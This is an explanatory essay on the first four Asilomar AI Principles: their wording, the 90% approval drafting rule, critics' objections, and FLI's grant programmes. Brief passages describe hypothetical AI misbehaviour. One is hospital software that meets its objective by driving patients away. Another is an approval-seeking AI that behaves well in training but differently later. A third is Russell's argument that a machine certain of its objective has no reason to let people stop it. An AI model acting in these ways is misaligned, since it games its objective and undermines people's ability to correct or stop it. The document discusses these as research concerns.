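# The first four Asilomar AI Principles: research goal, research funding, science-policy link and research culture

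## What the four principles say and how they were agreed

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and manage artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, drew them up with the participants of its Beneficial AI conference, held at the Asilomar conference grounds in California from 5 to 8 January 2017. Five of the statements concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and five longer-term issues. The first four, all in the research group, cover the aim of AI research, the funding that should go with it, contact between researchers and policymakers, and the way researchers treat one another. All 23 are voluntary. Signing them creates no legal duty, and nobody monitors or penalises signatories.

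In February 1975, some 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, had met at the same venue to settle the conditions for ending a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that a year later the US National Institutes of Health turned the scientists' containment rules into guidelines for the research it funded. The 2017 principles have no comparable means of enforcement.

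### The wording

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives each principle a label and a sentence or so of text. Principle 1, Research Goal, makes the aim of AI research "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Principle 2, Research Funding, is the longest of the 23. Under it, investment in AI should come with "funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use". That research takes in law, economics, ethics and the study of society as well as computer science, and the principle gives four examples of the "thorny questions" it has in view:

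- how to make AI systems robust against malfunction and hacking
- how to grow richer through automation while people keep their resources and their sense of purpose
- how to update legal systems so that they are fairer, keep pace with AI and manage its risks
- which values AI should follow, and what legal and ethical status it should have

The first three closely match the questions that headed sessions on the conference programme, which Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, published.

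Principle 3, Science-Policy Link, calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers. Principle 4, Research Culture, calls for a "culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among AI researchers and developers.

All four principles use "should", whereas Principles 13, 21 and 22 use "must". Most of the four also don't specify who should act. Principle 2 doesn't name a funder, so a company, a ministry, a university and a charity could each read it as a duty of the other three. Principle 4 doesn't specify who should foster the culture it describes. Principle 3 names two parties, but no forum where they would meet and no test of a healthy exchange. The principles set no dates or amounts. A firm that gave a thousand dollars to ethics research for every billion it spent on computing would stay within the letter of Principle 2. The text also has no provision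 for inaction, such as a progress report or a complaints procedure. These omissions are not unusual in a statement of aims, but they make it very hard to show that a signatory has broken one of the four.

### The drafting and the 90% rule

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into a set of principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and additions, and used the replies to revise the list heavily for the meeting.

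At Asilomar, small breakout groups discussed this list and wrote detailed comments. They proposed several new principles, improved old ones and, in several cases, wrote competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version of each principle and kept only those that at least 90% of them supported.

With 100 voters, then, a principle would survive ten refusals but not eleven. The number of refusals needed to remove a principle at Asilomar depends on how many people attended, and the published figures differ widely. Most accounts give somewhat more than 100, but Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, give almost 1,000, and Blue and Hogan give over 1,000.

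The two larger figures are wrong. Conn lists 157 participants, of whom 83 are standing in the group photograph, 58 are sitting and 16 are not in it. One of the 157 is marked only with a question mark. The list is incomplete, since Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, gave a talk and does not appear on it, but it is not missing anywhere near 800 people. Somebody may have confused attendance with signatures, which passed 1,000 within weeks. Blue and Hogan also cite the German paper and may have taken the number from there. If all 157 answered the final survey, 16 refusals were enough to strike out a principle.

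The rule probably favoured general wording, though this is an inference. If Principle 2 had told companies to spend 10% of their AI budgets on research into beneficial use, people who thought 5% was enough, who wanted 20%, or who thought governments should pay would all have had a reason to refuse it. The general version gives them no such reason. The mix of people in the room would have strengthened this effect. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* reproduces a remark to the news site Gizmodo by Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, who described the work as standard-setting "in a field that has no cohesive identity".

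However, the approval rule did not make every principle general. Principle 22, which calls for "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth, met the same approval threshold. The first four may be broad partly because the organisers began by looking for what many earlier reports had in common. FLI's account includes neither the rejected versions nor the votes, which would show whether the rule also made them broader.

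Signatures are a separate measure, since anyone can add a name on FLI's website. By 31 January 2017 there were more than 1,500, according to *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre whose co-founders spoke at the meeting. Bartosch and colleagues report that after six weeks more than 1,000 AI scientists and almost 2,000 other people had signed.

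The Future of Life Institute page now shows two different totals for signatories. A counter at the top shows 5,720. A sentence lower down gives 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, a total of 3,542, most likely because nobody revised it as the counter kept running. In October 2021 Mind Matters (2021), a news and commentary site hostile to the principles, was still giving 1,200 researchers and 2,500 others. The higher total consists of 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, so fewer than a third of the signatories work in the field. Signatories who had not been at Asilomar signed a finished text.

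### Two objections to the process

Bartosch and colleagues wrote their commentary, the VDW paper, for the Federation of German Scientists (VDW in German), which traces its origin to a 1957 warning by eighteen scientists against nuclear armament. They likewise treat AI as a hazard comparable to nuclear war and climate change. They call the principles "an excellent starting point for discussions" and welcome that leading researchers acknowledged the danger at all. But they deny that the list can be used to define or enforce absolute limits on AI, because too many of its terms are undefined and it is unclear who would have the right to define them.

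Their main complaint is about the 90% rule. One of the co-authors, Rehbein, a professor of digital humanities at Passau, had made the argument separately in *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2018), using the example of autonomous weapons. The list warns against an arms race in such weapons (Principle 18) but contains no ban on them. Rehbein finds this unsurprising, since a minority of little more than 10% could have kept a ban off the list, and adds that the high threshold excludes critics and minorities generally.

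Suppose 85 out of 100 people want to ban autonomous weapons and 15 do not. Under the Asilomar rule, which requires 90% approval, the ban fails. If the weapons instead needed 90 votes before anyone could use them, they would get only 15 and stay forbidden. The same opinions produce opposite results because a supermajority requirement protects the default. At Asilomar the default was that development goes ahead. Rehbein and the VDW authors want restraint to be the default, and they appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule in EU law that serious possible harm justifies protective action before there is proof. EU law does not prescribe a 90% approval vote, which is their own reversal of the Asilomar rule.

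This is a strong argument about prohibitions, but it applies less to Principles 1 to 4, which forbid very little. Nobody has to prove a danger before increasing research funding or improving contact with policymakers. A failed vote at Asilomar also permitted nothing, because it left the law unchanged. The objection matters most if governments come to treat the list as the limit of what they may reasonably demand, and Bartosch and colleagues doubt that voluntary agreements among researchers can control AI without democratic institutions.

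Blue and Hogan, two scholars at Canadian universities, criticize the meeting for being invitation-only. They argue that this let the people who develop AI, and who stand to profit from it, set the terms of public debate, while everyone else only received the conclusions. They see the same fault in the 1975 meeting, and note that participants in a follow-up workshop twenty-five years later judged the model out of date, partly because scientists by then had commercial conflicts of interest. They also call the principles "a harmful diversion" and accuse FLI of using them to spread longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe should be a priority, while documented harms from existing systems get less attention.

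The basic description is fair. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, a short summary of its work in this area, calls the institute's conferences "invite-only". Conn names Elon Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the sponsors, and three of the seven members of the scientific organising committee had posts at Microsoft, Google or IBM.

Other parts of Blue and Hogan's case conflict with the record of the conference. Meredith Whittaker, whom they count among the critical scholars who were conspicuously absent, is in the seated row of the photograph. The session on law asked how to update legal systems and treaties, whereas they describe sessions that dwelt on ways to circumvent regulation. Its speakers included Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, so the participants were not all developers. Their central complaint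 still holds, because it depends only on the facts that FLI chose the guests and the wider public had no vote.

The organisers say they meant the list to open a debate. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they hoped it would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". On its discussion page for the principles, FLI invited readers to "feel free to disagree". Some signatories took up the invitation. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle against assuming upper limits on AI (Principle 19), but told FLI that he found it bothersome because it hinted that superhuman AI was imminent and so distracted from nearer problems such as job loss.

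That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to end the debate, but it doesn't address Blue and Hogan's concern about who got to start it. FLI also now claims that the list does more than start conversations. It ranks the list among the most influential sets of governance principles and uses it to guide its own work.

### The principles among other AI guidelines

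Dozens of organisations published AI principles around 2017. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) compared 22 sets of guidelines, including the Asilomar list. Hagendorff calls the method semi-systematic. Hagendorff searched several search engines and databases using six terms, followed every link in the first 25 results, then checked the references and a public inventory of guidelines for anything missing. Hagendorff excluded documents more than five years old, most documents about a single country and most company policies. The sample included only guidelines in English. Hagendorff then marked which of 22 issues each document discussed explicitly, counting brief mentions only if the document contained nothing else.

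The Asilomar list, one of the shorter texts at 646 words, covers 12 of the 22 issues. Across the whole set, 16 guidelines deal with transparency or openness, 10 with a link between science and policy, and 8 with more, or more responsible, research funding. Privacy and fairness are the most common issues, with 18 guidelines each. This suggests that only a minority of guideline writers shared the concerns of Principles 2 and 3. The transparency figure overstates attention to Principle 4, because Hagendorff's category is broad, while Principle 4 is about openness among researchers and developers. The table has no row for cooperation between researchers.

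Hagendorff asks whether guidelines affect decisions in AI and answers, "No, most often not." Part of the evidence is an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues (2018) asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to make eleven ethical decisions from software work. Some participants had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, but their answers did not differ significantly from the others' on any of the decisions.

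The other reasons are economic. Companies reward speed and profit, they seldom train engineers in ethics or give them a way to raise concerns, and guidelines carry no penalty that could outweigh these incentives. Hagendorff quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who said ethics had become "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". Hagendorff thinks guidelines may even do harm if they persuade legislators that science and industry can govern themselves.

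The experiment is only indirect evidence about the first four Asilomar principles. It tested individuals on imagined cases and used a different code, whereas Principles 2 and 3 depend mostly on funders and governments. Hagendorff finds it hard to judge whether efforts to link science and policy are succeeding. The economic explanation applies more easily to the principles, since a funder loses nothing by ignoring Principle 2.

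Signs of the principles' influence are easier to find in later writing and campaigns. Bartosch and colleagues credit the list with prompting the University of Montreal to begin drafting its own principles in 2017, and some 60 scientists from 30 countries to call for a boycott of the South Korean institute KAIST over its work with an arms manufacturer. They offer no evidence that either depended on the list. The link is clearer in FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Blue and Hogan point out that the letter cited the Asilomar principles in support, particularly Principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with commensurate care and resources.

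## Principle 1: beneficial rather than undirected intelligence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had drawn the contrast in Principle 1 earlier, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short essay for the website Edge. He proposed that AI research change its goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He compared this with nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is an ordinary part of the research.

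Russell later defined a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, and beneficial to the extent that they are likely to achieve ours. A machine can be intelligent without being beneficial when people give it an incomplete objective. If a hospital tells its software to shorten the waiting list and doesn't mention health, the software can succeed by getting patients to give up and go home, and a more capable version will find more ways to make them leave.

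The idea soon had thousands of supporters. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a private conference that FLI organised for AI leaders and researchers from other fields, followed by an open letter. The letter's page is now dated October 2015, but Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it on 11 January. *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter with nearly 7,000 signatures, starting with Russell's. The three founders of DeepMind signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI.

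The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) observed that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". It recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", in addition to research on capability. Principle 1 is closer to Russell's essay, since it makes benefit the goal of AI research as a whole.

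The letter's explanation also equates benefit with obedience to "we", a gap that Principle 1 inherited. A system can do exactly what its users want and still harm other people, as a guided missile does.

### The responsibility of the people who build AI

*Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017), one of a series of articles on the principles that FLI published in 2017, presents Principle 1 as the one from which all the others derive. Conn writes that for a long time researchers had good reason to think only about getting their programs to work, because those programs were too limited to threaten anyone. By 2017 AI was already affecting society, sometimes through bias and discrimination, yet many in the field still accepted the idea that developers were not responsible for how people used their products.

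Conn reports Russell's comparison with civil engineers, who could never design a bridge and leave someone else to "worry about whether it stays up". The comparison fits accidents better than misuse, because an engineer is responsible for a badly made bridge that collapses but not for a smuggler who drives across it. Russell's argument therefore covers AI that is defective because it fails to do what people want. It doesn't show that developers are responsible when their AI works perfectly for somebody with bad aims.

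Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, made that further claim. He told Conn that "it's not okay to be neutral" and that people who help to make enormously powerful tools must do what they can to push them in a beneficial direction. If everyone treats the use of AI as somebody else's problem, Greene argued, people who already have power will gain more of it, because that is the path of least resistance. This prediction is most convincing for systems that only a few organisations can afford to build. It is weaker for AI that anyone can download, though even there the people with the most computers have an advantage.

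Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the Asilomar conference, gave a different reason in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). He argues that engineers cannot leave all responsibility for their products to lawyers and ethicists, even if that division of labor is efficient, because the products would not exist without the engineers. He says engineers also make ethical choices without noticing. His example is health apps that didn't track menstrual periods because the men who programmed them hadn't thought of it.

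These arguments apply more strongly to researchers whose work is closer to a product. A mathematician who finds a faster way to multiply matrices, the main calculation in modern AI, helps both cancer screening and missile guidance and cannot favour one over the other. A company that sells access to a finished model can choose its customers and decide which requests the model should refuse. Principle 1 applies to "AI research" without distinguishing between these cases.

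### Whether "undirected" and "beneficial" are opposites

The principle's wording has drawn more criticism than its intention. Bartosch and colleagues call the connection between "directed" and "beneficial" illogical because the two belong to different categories. Something undirected can be useful, and people produce plenty of harmful things under full control. Blue and Hogan repeat this objection and refer readers to the VDW paper for more, so their criticism is hardly independent. Richard Stevens, a lawyer who wrote the 2021 commentary for Mind Matters, suspects a "semantic trick", because readers who take "undirected" and "beneficial" as opposites will assume that any directed intelligence is beneficial.

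Examples are easy to find for every combination, if "directed" means that somebody chose the purpose:

| | Beneficial | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed** | AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins and which biologists use in their research | An autonomous weapon that a dictatorship uses to kill dissidents |
| **Undirected** | A language model that turns out to translate, although its developers trained it only to predict the next word | The same model repeating prejudices from its training text, which nobody set out to teach it |

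The critics are therefore right that neither property guarantees the other. But "not this but that" doesn't have to contrast opposites. Someone who wants "not a cheap car but a safe one" knows that some cheap cars are safe. Taken literally, Principle 1 requires AI to be both directed and beneficial. Bartosch and colleagues ask for nearly the same two things, since they want researchers to control the intelligence and to ensure that it always acts in an ecologically and socially sustainable way. Their objection still holds to the extent that the principle's wording is misleading, because a hurried reader could conclude that direction is enough.

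Susan Craw, an AI researcher at Robert Gordon University, also found the wording "a little strange" because of "undirected". Craw told Conn that it might be better to start with benefit, which Craw considered the better-defined idea.

The Chinese text happens to follow that order. In a bilingual copy of the Future of Life Institute's list on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website, it translates literally as "intelligence that is beneficial (to humanity) rather than not under (human) control". The words in brackets are additions. They specify who should benefit and what "undirected" means, which the English leaves open. They also narrow the principle. The language model in the table would no longer count as undirected, because its developers can retrain it or switch it off.

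Bartosch and colleagues likewise translate "undirected" as "uncontrolled". Their translation is weak evidence of what the drafters meant, because it also turns Principle 19's warning against "strong assumptions" about the upper limits of AI into a warning against assumptions that are too high.

Russell used "direction" in another way in slides for a talk. He responded to the suggestion that we avoid dangerous AI by giving it no explicit goals, saying that we need to "steer straight, not remove the steering wheel". On this view, an AI system without a chosen goal is not safe, because it will still do something.

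### Yampolskiy's case for aiming at benefit

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, gave Conn the best available defence of putting the two words together. It has four premises, of which Yampolskiy leaves the last unstated:

- Possible intelligent agents vary without limit, both in design and in goals.
- Very few of those goals match human values, and most of the others would make an agent hostile or indifferent to people.
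- An indifferent AI is also very dangerous.
- Developers who don't aim at a particular goal will get something like a random pick from all the possible ones.

If all four claims are true, undirected intelligence is almost certain to be harmful, so the contrast in Principle 1 makes sense even though "beneficial" and "undirected" are not opposites.

Whether the premise about indifference holds depends on how capable the AI is. A spam filter is indifferent to human welfare and does little damage. Indifference becomes dangerous once a system can take resources that people need or stop them from interfering with it. Yampolskiy was discussing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, and the premise is reasonable for such systems. It gives much less support to a rule for all AI research.

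The meaning of "most" is also unclear for an infinite set of goals, because there is no agreed way to measure shares of it. This matters less than it may seem, because people need many things at once, including food, air and some say over their own lives. A goal chosen without regard to people is likely to leave out at least one of these.

The assumption of a random pick is the weakest part of the argument, because developers train language models on text that people wrote, reward the answers that people prefer and withdraw products that customers hate. Suppose that only one possible goal in a million is good for people, which would make a random pick almost hopeless. If training narrows the field to ten goals that fit it, and five of them are good, the chance of a good one is still one in two. Nobody knows the real proportion. It could be much lower than half, because an AI whose only goal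 is approval may behave just as well in training as one that aims at people's welfare, and the difference may show only later.

This criticism weakens Yampolskiy's pessimism more than it weakens Principle 1. Developers who reward helpful answers are already directing their systems. If ordinary training produces decent AI, that suggests beneficial AI is easier to build than Yampolskiy thinks, but it doesn't suggest that developers can stop directing their systems. Direction is therefore probably close to necessary for very capable systems.

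It is not sufficient, for two reasons. Developers may pursue a good goal and fail to achieve it, as with the hospital software, or they may succeed in building something harmful on purpose, as with the dictator's weapon. Yampolskiy's argument does not help prevent the second kind of harm.

Russell's later proposal, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, addresses the danger that a machine's objective will miss what people want. He argues that people cannot necessarily put their values into words, so a machine should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what they are. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. If the machine first lets a person who knows whether the plan is good block a bad one, the average rises to 6, because the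 possible loss is removed. The machine therefore has a reason to let people stop it, which it would not have if it were certain of its objective.

The result depends on the person judging correctly and having wishes that are acceptable to everyone else. Directing AI in Russell's sense therefore still requires deciding whose objectives count.

### What "beneficial" means and who decides

Lin broadly agreed with Principle 1 but thought it might "get hung up" on the word "beneficial". The word means different things to different people, and producing the greatest benefit usually involves going against the interests of some group. In the interview with Conn, Lin added that the principle is therefore implicitly consequentialist, meaning that it assumes only outcomes make an action right or wrong. Consequentialism can justify severe harm to a few people if the total gain to others is large enough.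 Lin worried that engineers, who are used to weighing costs and benefits, might not notice that they have taken a side in an ethical dispute.

Other principles partly address this concern. Under Principle 11, AI should be compatible with human dignity, rights and freedoms, which would exclude some harms however large the total benefit. But the list has no rule for cases where rights and benefits conflict.

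John Havens, who ran an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems at the engineering association IEEE, told Conn, "I love the word beneficial." Havens thought that people tend to assume intelligence is good in itself, and that adding "beneficial" means they have to ask what the benefit is, who receives it and what they are prioritizing. Lin and Havens both say that the word has no definition yet, but Lin sees this as a fault, while Havens sees it as a reason to ask those questions.

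A practical weakness of the invitation is that nobody has to accept it. A company can sign Principle 1 without saying whom its products benefit, and thousands of people have signed without agreeing on a definition of "beneficial". Including a definition might have kept the principle off the list, given the 90% approval rule.

Rehbein worries more about who will define "beneficial" than about the lack of a definition. An autonomous weapon is very useful to the manufacturer that profits from it and to a totalitarian regime that can use it to kill dissidents, but its potential victims will see it differently. Rehbein fears that a Silicon Valley avant-garde will decide how everyone lives, and wants all those affected to negotiate a charter on what it should mean to be human in future.

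The example is persuasive partly because of the German wording. FLI published a German version of the principles after the English one, but Rehbein quotes the English phrase "beneficial intelligence" and then discusses it as *nützlich*, "useful". The English VDW paper also uses "useful". Anything that serves its owner's purpose is useful, including a weapon, whereas "beneficial" suggests doing good. An English reader could answer that a dictator's weapon is useful but not beneficial. That answer doesn't resolve Rehbein's question in harder cases. For example, a government may sincerely believe that autonomous weapons benefit its citizens by deterring an attack, while the people in range of them disagree. Principle 14 says that AI should benefit as many people as possible, but it doesn't specify whose estimate of the benefit to use.

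Bartosch and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary products. They say consumers' combined purchases cannot show whether a society wants the efficiency that AI brings, because people may lose skills as life becomes more convenient. They point to gyms, where people exercise because everyday life no longer requires physical effort. In their view, society should first decide whether it wants the gains at all and then how to distribute them. For this they want a legitimate research policy that defines ethically responsible innovation in detail.

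Stevens, in Mind Matters, fears almost exactly that. Stevens expects "educated experts somewhere in government and academia" to decide what is beneficial, and objects to giving them that power. The German critics are more afraid of companies. Neither side has reason to be reassured by Principle 1, and a fuller definition of "beneficial" wouldn't help much, because they disagree about who has the authority to write it.

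### From directing research to prohibiting superintelligence

In 2017 FLI's response to Principle 1 was to encourage more research aimed at beneficial AI, and Conn's article ended with an invitation to apply for a grant. In a letter of March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI instead called for a six-month pause. According to Blue and Hogan, the pause was meant to give laboratories and experts time to develop and introduce safety protocols.

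In 2025 FLI went further with a statement that it summarises as a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would have no set end date and would remain until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". FLI's website shows 134,015 signatures, about twelve times as many as for the 2015 letter.

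There is a good case that this extends Principle 1. If the goal is beneficial intelligence and nobody yet knows how to direct a superintelligence, building one would violate the principle. The two conditions also correspond to the two disputed words. Scientific consensus on control concerns whether the AI would be directed, and public support concerns who decides that it is beneficial. Principle 23 of the 2017 list set a similar condition, that superintelligence should "only be developed" for the benefit of all humanity. FLI has not disowned the list. In the month of the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) presented it to the United Nations as one of the earliest tools of AI governance.

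The prohibition that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported in 2025 can be seen as an abandonment of its earlier position. According to the preamble to its *AI Principles*, the "continued development" of AI under the principles will offer "amazing opportunities". Principle 1 gives researchers a goal on the assumption that they will continue their work, while a prohibition takes that choice away from them. FLI's 2025 position is closer to that of its German critics in 2018 than to the preamble. Bartosch and colleagues complained that Principle 19 avoided any absolute limit on AI development, which is the kind of limit a prohibition sets. Rehbein wrote that the slowness of lawmaking ought to lead to a moratorium, but thought one barely conceivable because of the economic and political interests involved.

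On balance, FLI has kept the aim of Principle 1 but no longer believes that researchers will achieve it voluntarily. The prohibition covers only superintelligence, so other AI research can continue towards the original goal.

The change also alters who gains from vague wording. The 2025 statement's terms "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in" are about as undefined as "beneficial" in Principle 1. But the statement would make developers wait until arguments over the meaning of its terms were settled, while Principle 1 lets them carry on during such arguments.

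## Principle 2: funding research on beneficial use

Researchers who accept Principle 1 still need funding to pursue it. In an interview published in the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2015), FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that all earlier investment in AI had gone into making systems more intelligent, and that FLI's first grants were the first investment in managing them wisely. Tegmark exaggerated a little, because one of the grants went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had been working on the problem for years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that co-funded the grants, made the narrower claim that no earlier grant programme had explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

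Principle 2 generalises this into a rule for all investment in AI, but it doesn't specify who should pay for the research, what share of investment should go to it, or by when. It also doesn't require the research to be new, so a company could count what it already pays staff to protect its servers from hackers.

### The four sample questions

Each of the four sample questions needs a different kind of researcher, and the Future of Life Institute had already funded work on all four before the conference. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes the projects.

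Computer scientists work to make AI robust by proving properties of programs, attacking them and testing them in unfamiliar conditions. Thomas Dietterich's project was to develop algorithms that detect changes in the world that their designers didn't foresee. Such a system would first exclude unsafe actions, then look for the most useful one that remained. It would also request human help.

Answering the question about prosperity requires economists and sociologists, who can study which jobs disappear, who receives the gains and how people live without paid work. Michael Webb of Stanford received a grant to study AI's economic effects, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a meeting on the future of work.

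Updating the law requires legal scholars who understand the technology. Peter Asaro studied liability for autonomous software, which is hard to assign because the software's makers may be unable to predict what it does. Victims also cannot sue the software, since it is not a legal person.

Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have to work together on what values and status AI should have. Vincent Conitzer's team planned to survey people's moral judgements and build a system that considers rights, promises and motives as well as consequences.

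### The grants of 2015 and 2018

The money came mainly from Elon Musk, who committed $10 million in January 2015 after seeing how many AI researchers had signed FLI's open letter. Most of it was for technical research, according to the Cambridge research centre CSER (2015), which Musk advised. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced about $7 million in grants to 37 winning teams. The largest grant, $1.5 million, was for a strategic research centre under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

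Musk had capped his share of this round at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now lists a total of $6.5 million, about $0.7 million less than those two amounts combined. The difference may be money that the institute planned to award but didn't pay out, since it renewed grants year by year.

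FLI announced a second round of grants in December 2017. Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) quotes Principles 1 and 2 and gives their goals as the purpose of the grants. FLI narrowed the subject to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks, on the grounds that other funders had begun to cover nearer-term problems. It expected to spend about 70% of the money on computer science and related fields and 30% on economics, law, ethics, policy and education.

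Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists the ten winners.

| | First round (2015) | Second round (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| **Applicants** | Nearly 300 | 181 |
| **Grants** | 37 | 10 |
| **Amount** | $6.5 million to $7 million | $2 million |
| **Donors** | Musk and Open Philanthropy | Musk |
| **Subject** | Robust and beneficial AI | Safe and beneficial AGI |

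Judging by their titles, two of the ten projects in 2018 were mainly about governance or incentives: Allan Dafoe's programme on governing AI ($276,000) and The Anh Han's study of whether competitors in an AI race would keep safety agreements ($224,747). Together they received a quarter of the money, a little below the planned 30%. But no title mentions law, jobs or the distribution of wealth, so the first round of grants that cited Principle 2 appears to have funded little work on the second and third sample questions.

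According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), the applicants had asked for $47 million, of which FLI could fund about 4%. That suggests a shortage of money, though some of the proposals may have been weak. In 2015, Open Philanthropy found that year's applications strong overall, but significantly fewer were very strong than it had expected from FLI's information.

### What the first round achieved

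The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the grantees with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops, including workshops they only took part in. Neither figure shows how much of the work would have happened without the grants.

Open Philanthropy tried to estimate this in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before joining the foundation, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked promising and unlikely to have happened without the funding. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, and these people might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy thought this was also true of at least some of the six policy and strategy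 projects, and it probably wouldn't have funded any of the six itself.

These are rough judgements by a co-funder that had not examined the projects in depth, and FLI's staff reviewed the page before publication. Still, the foundation reported disappointing findings. Two of the roughly eight projects that its own money had probably rescued had made less progress than expected. Many grants averaged about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation expected a single graduate student to cost. It had also become more worried that researchers would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it.

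FLI said in its second call for proposals that it would not fund such relabelled projects. Principle 2 has no equivalent safeguard, and a company that decides for itself what counts as beneficial-use research can relabel projects more easily than an applicant who has to convince a panel.

One of the 2015 grants funded Paula Boddington's *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Boddington, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that codes of professional ethics assume that professionals have adequate control over what they provide. In *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*, Boddington told Davey (2017) that an engineer cannot plead ignorance when a building falls down, but AI researchers often cannot explain how their systems reach decisions. A code for AI therefore has to deal with mistakes that the AI's makers could not foresee. In such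 cases, Boddington wants the makers at least to be open about the risks and how much they don't know.

Hagendorff left Boddington's book out of the comparison of AI guidelines for the mistaken reason that it "merely repeats the Asilomar principles". The principles take up about eight of the book's 111 pages, and much of that is criticism. Boddington finds the research principles hard to disagree with but complains that they leave out the public, and asks who will provide the funding for Principle 2. A better reason to exclude the book would have been that it discusses how to write a code but doesn't offer one.

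### Research before strong AI, with public money

Bartosch and colleagues support the principle's call for accompanying research and specify that it should examine the risks of AI and whether a society could undo the changes AI brings about. They want this research to start with existing systems and, above all, to be done before anyone creates strong AI, which they define as AI that can learn in general and develop itself.

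The timing follows from their view of how control could fail. If a strong AI improves itself faster than people can learn, at some point nobody will be able to follow or correct what it does. Research that begins after that point cannot prevent the loss of control, however well funded it is. Principle 2 therefore has, in effect, a deadline, but funders cannot put a date on it because nobody knows when strong AI will arrive.

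The VDW paper also calls for public funding of basic research across law, ethics, economics, the social sciences, psychology and computer science, leading to concrete guidelines for people who design AI. It suggests pilot projects in confined settings, where mistakes would do limited permanent damage and independent auditors could examine the results. The paper observes that economic and political interests can keep AI research unpublished, which is one reason to prefer public money. Governments have such interests too, especially in military AI, so public funding would need its own guarantee of publication.

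### Companies that study their own products

Boddington's doubts about private funding start from companies' duties to shareholders and their need to stay solvent. A company that pays for research on "benefit" may conclude that people benefit from steps that make them dependent on its products. Even honest researchers could produce a biased body of work, because the company chooses which questions they study.

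Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, sees a conflict of interest at universities too, because companies finance much of their AI research. Hadley, a data scientist, rated nine policies for responsible AI and recommended that government agencies and professional societies give research funding high priority and that companies give it low priority. The ratings are Hadley's own judgements from reading the literature.

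A dispute at Google in 2020 illustrates the danger inside a company. Managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She left after objecting, in what Google called a resignation and Gebru called a dismissal. Google argued that the paper ignored relevant research, but on either account the company could stop its staff from publishing under its name.

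The companies can fairly reply that they have the newest models, the computers and many of the people who understand the models. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of a model that its developer keeps secret, or examine it before release. Hadley accepts that research by large technology companies has led to important findings and useful tools.

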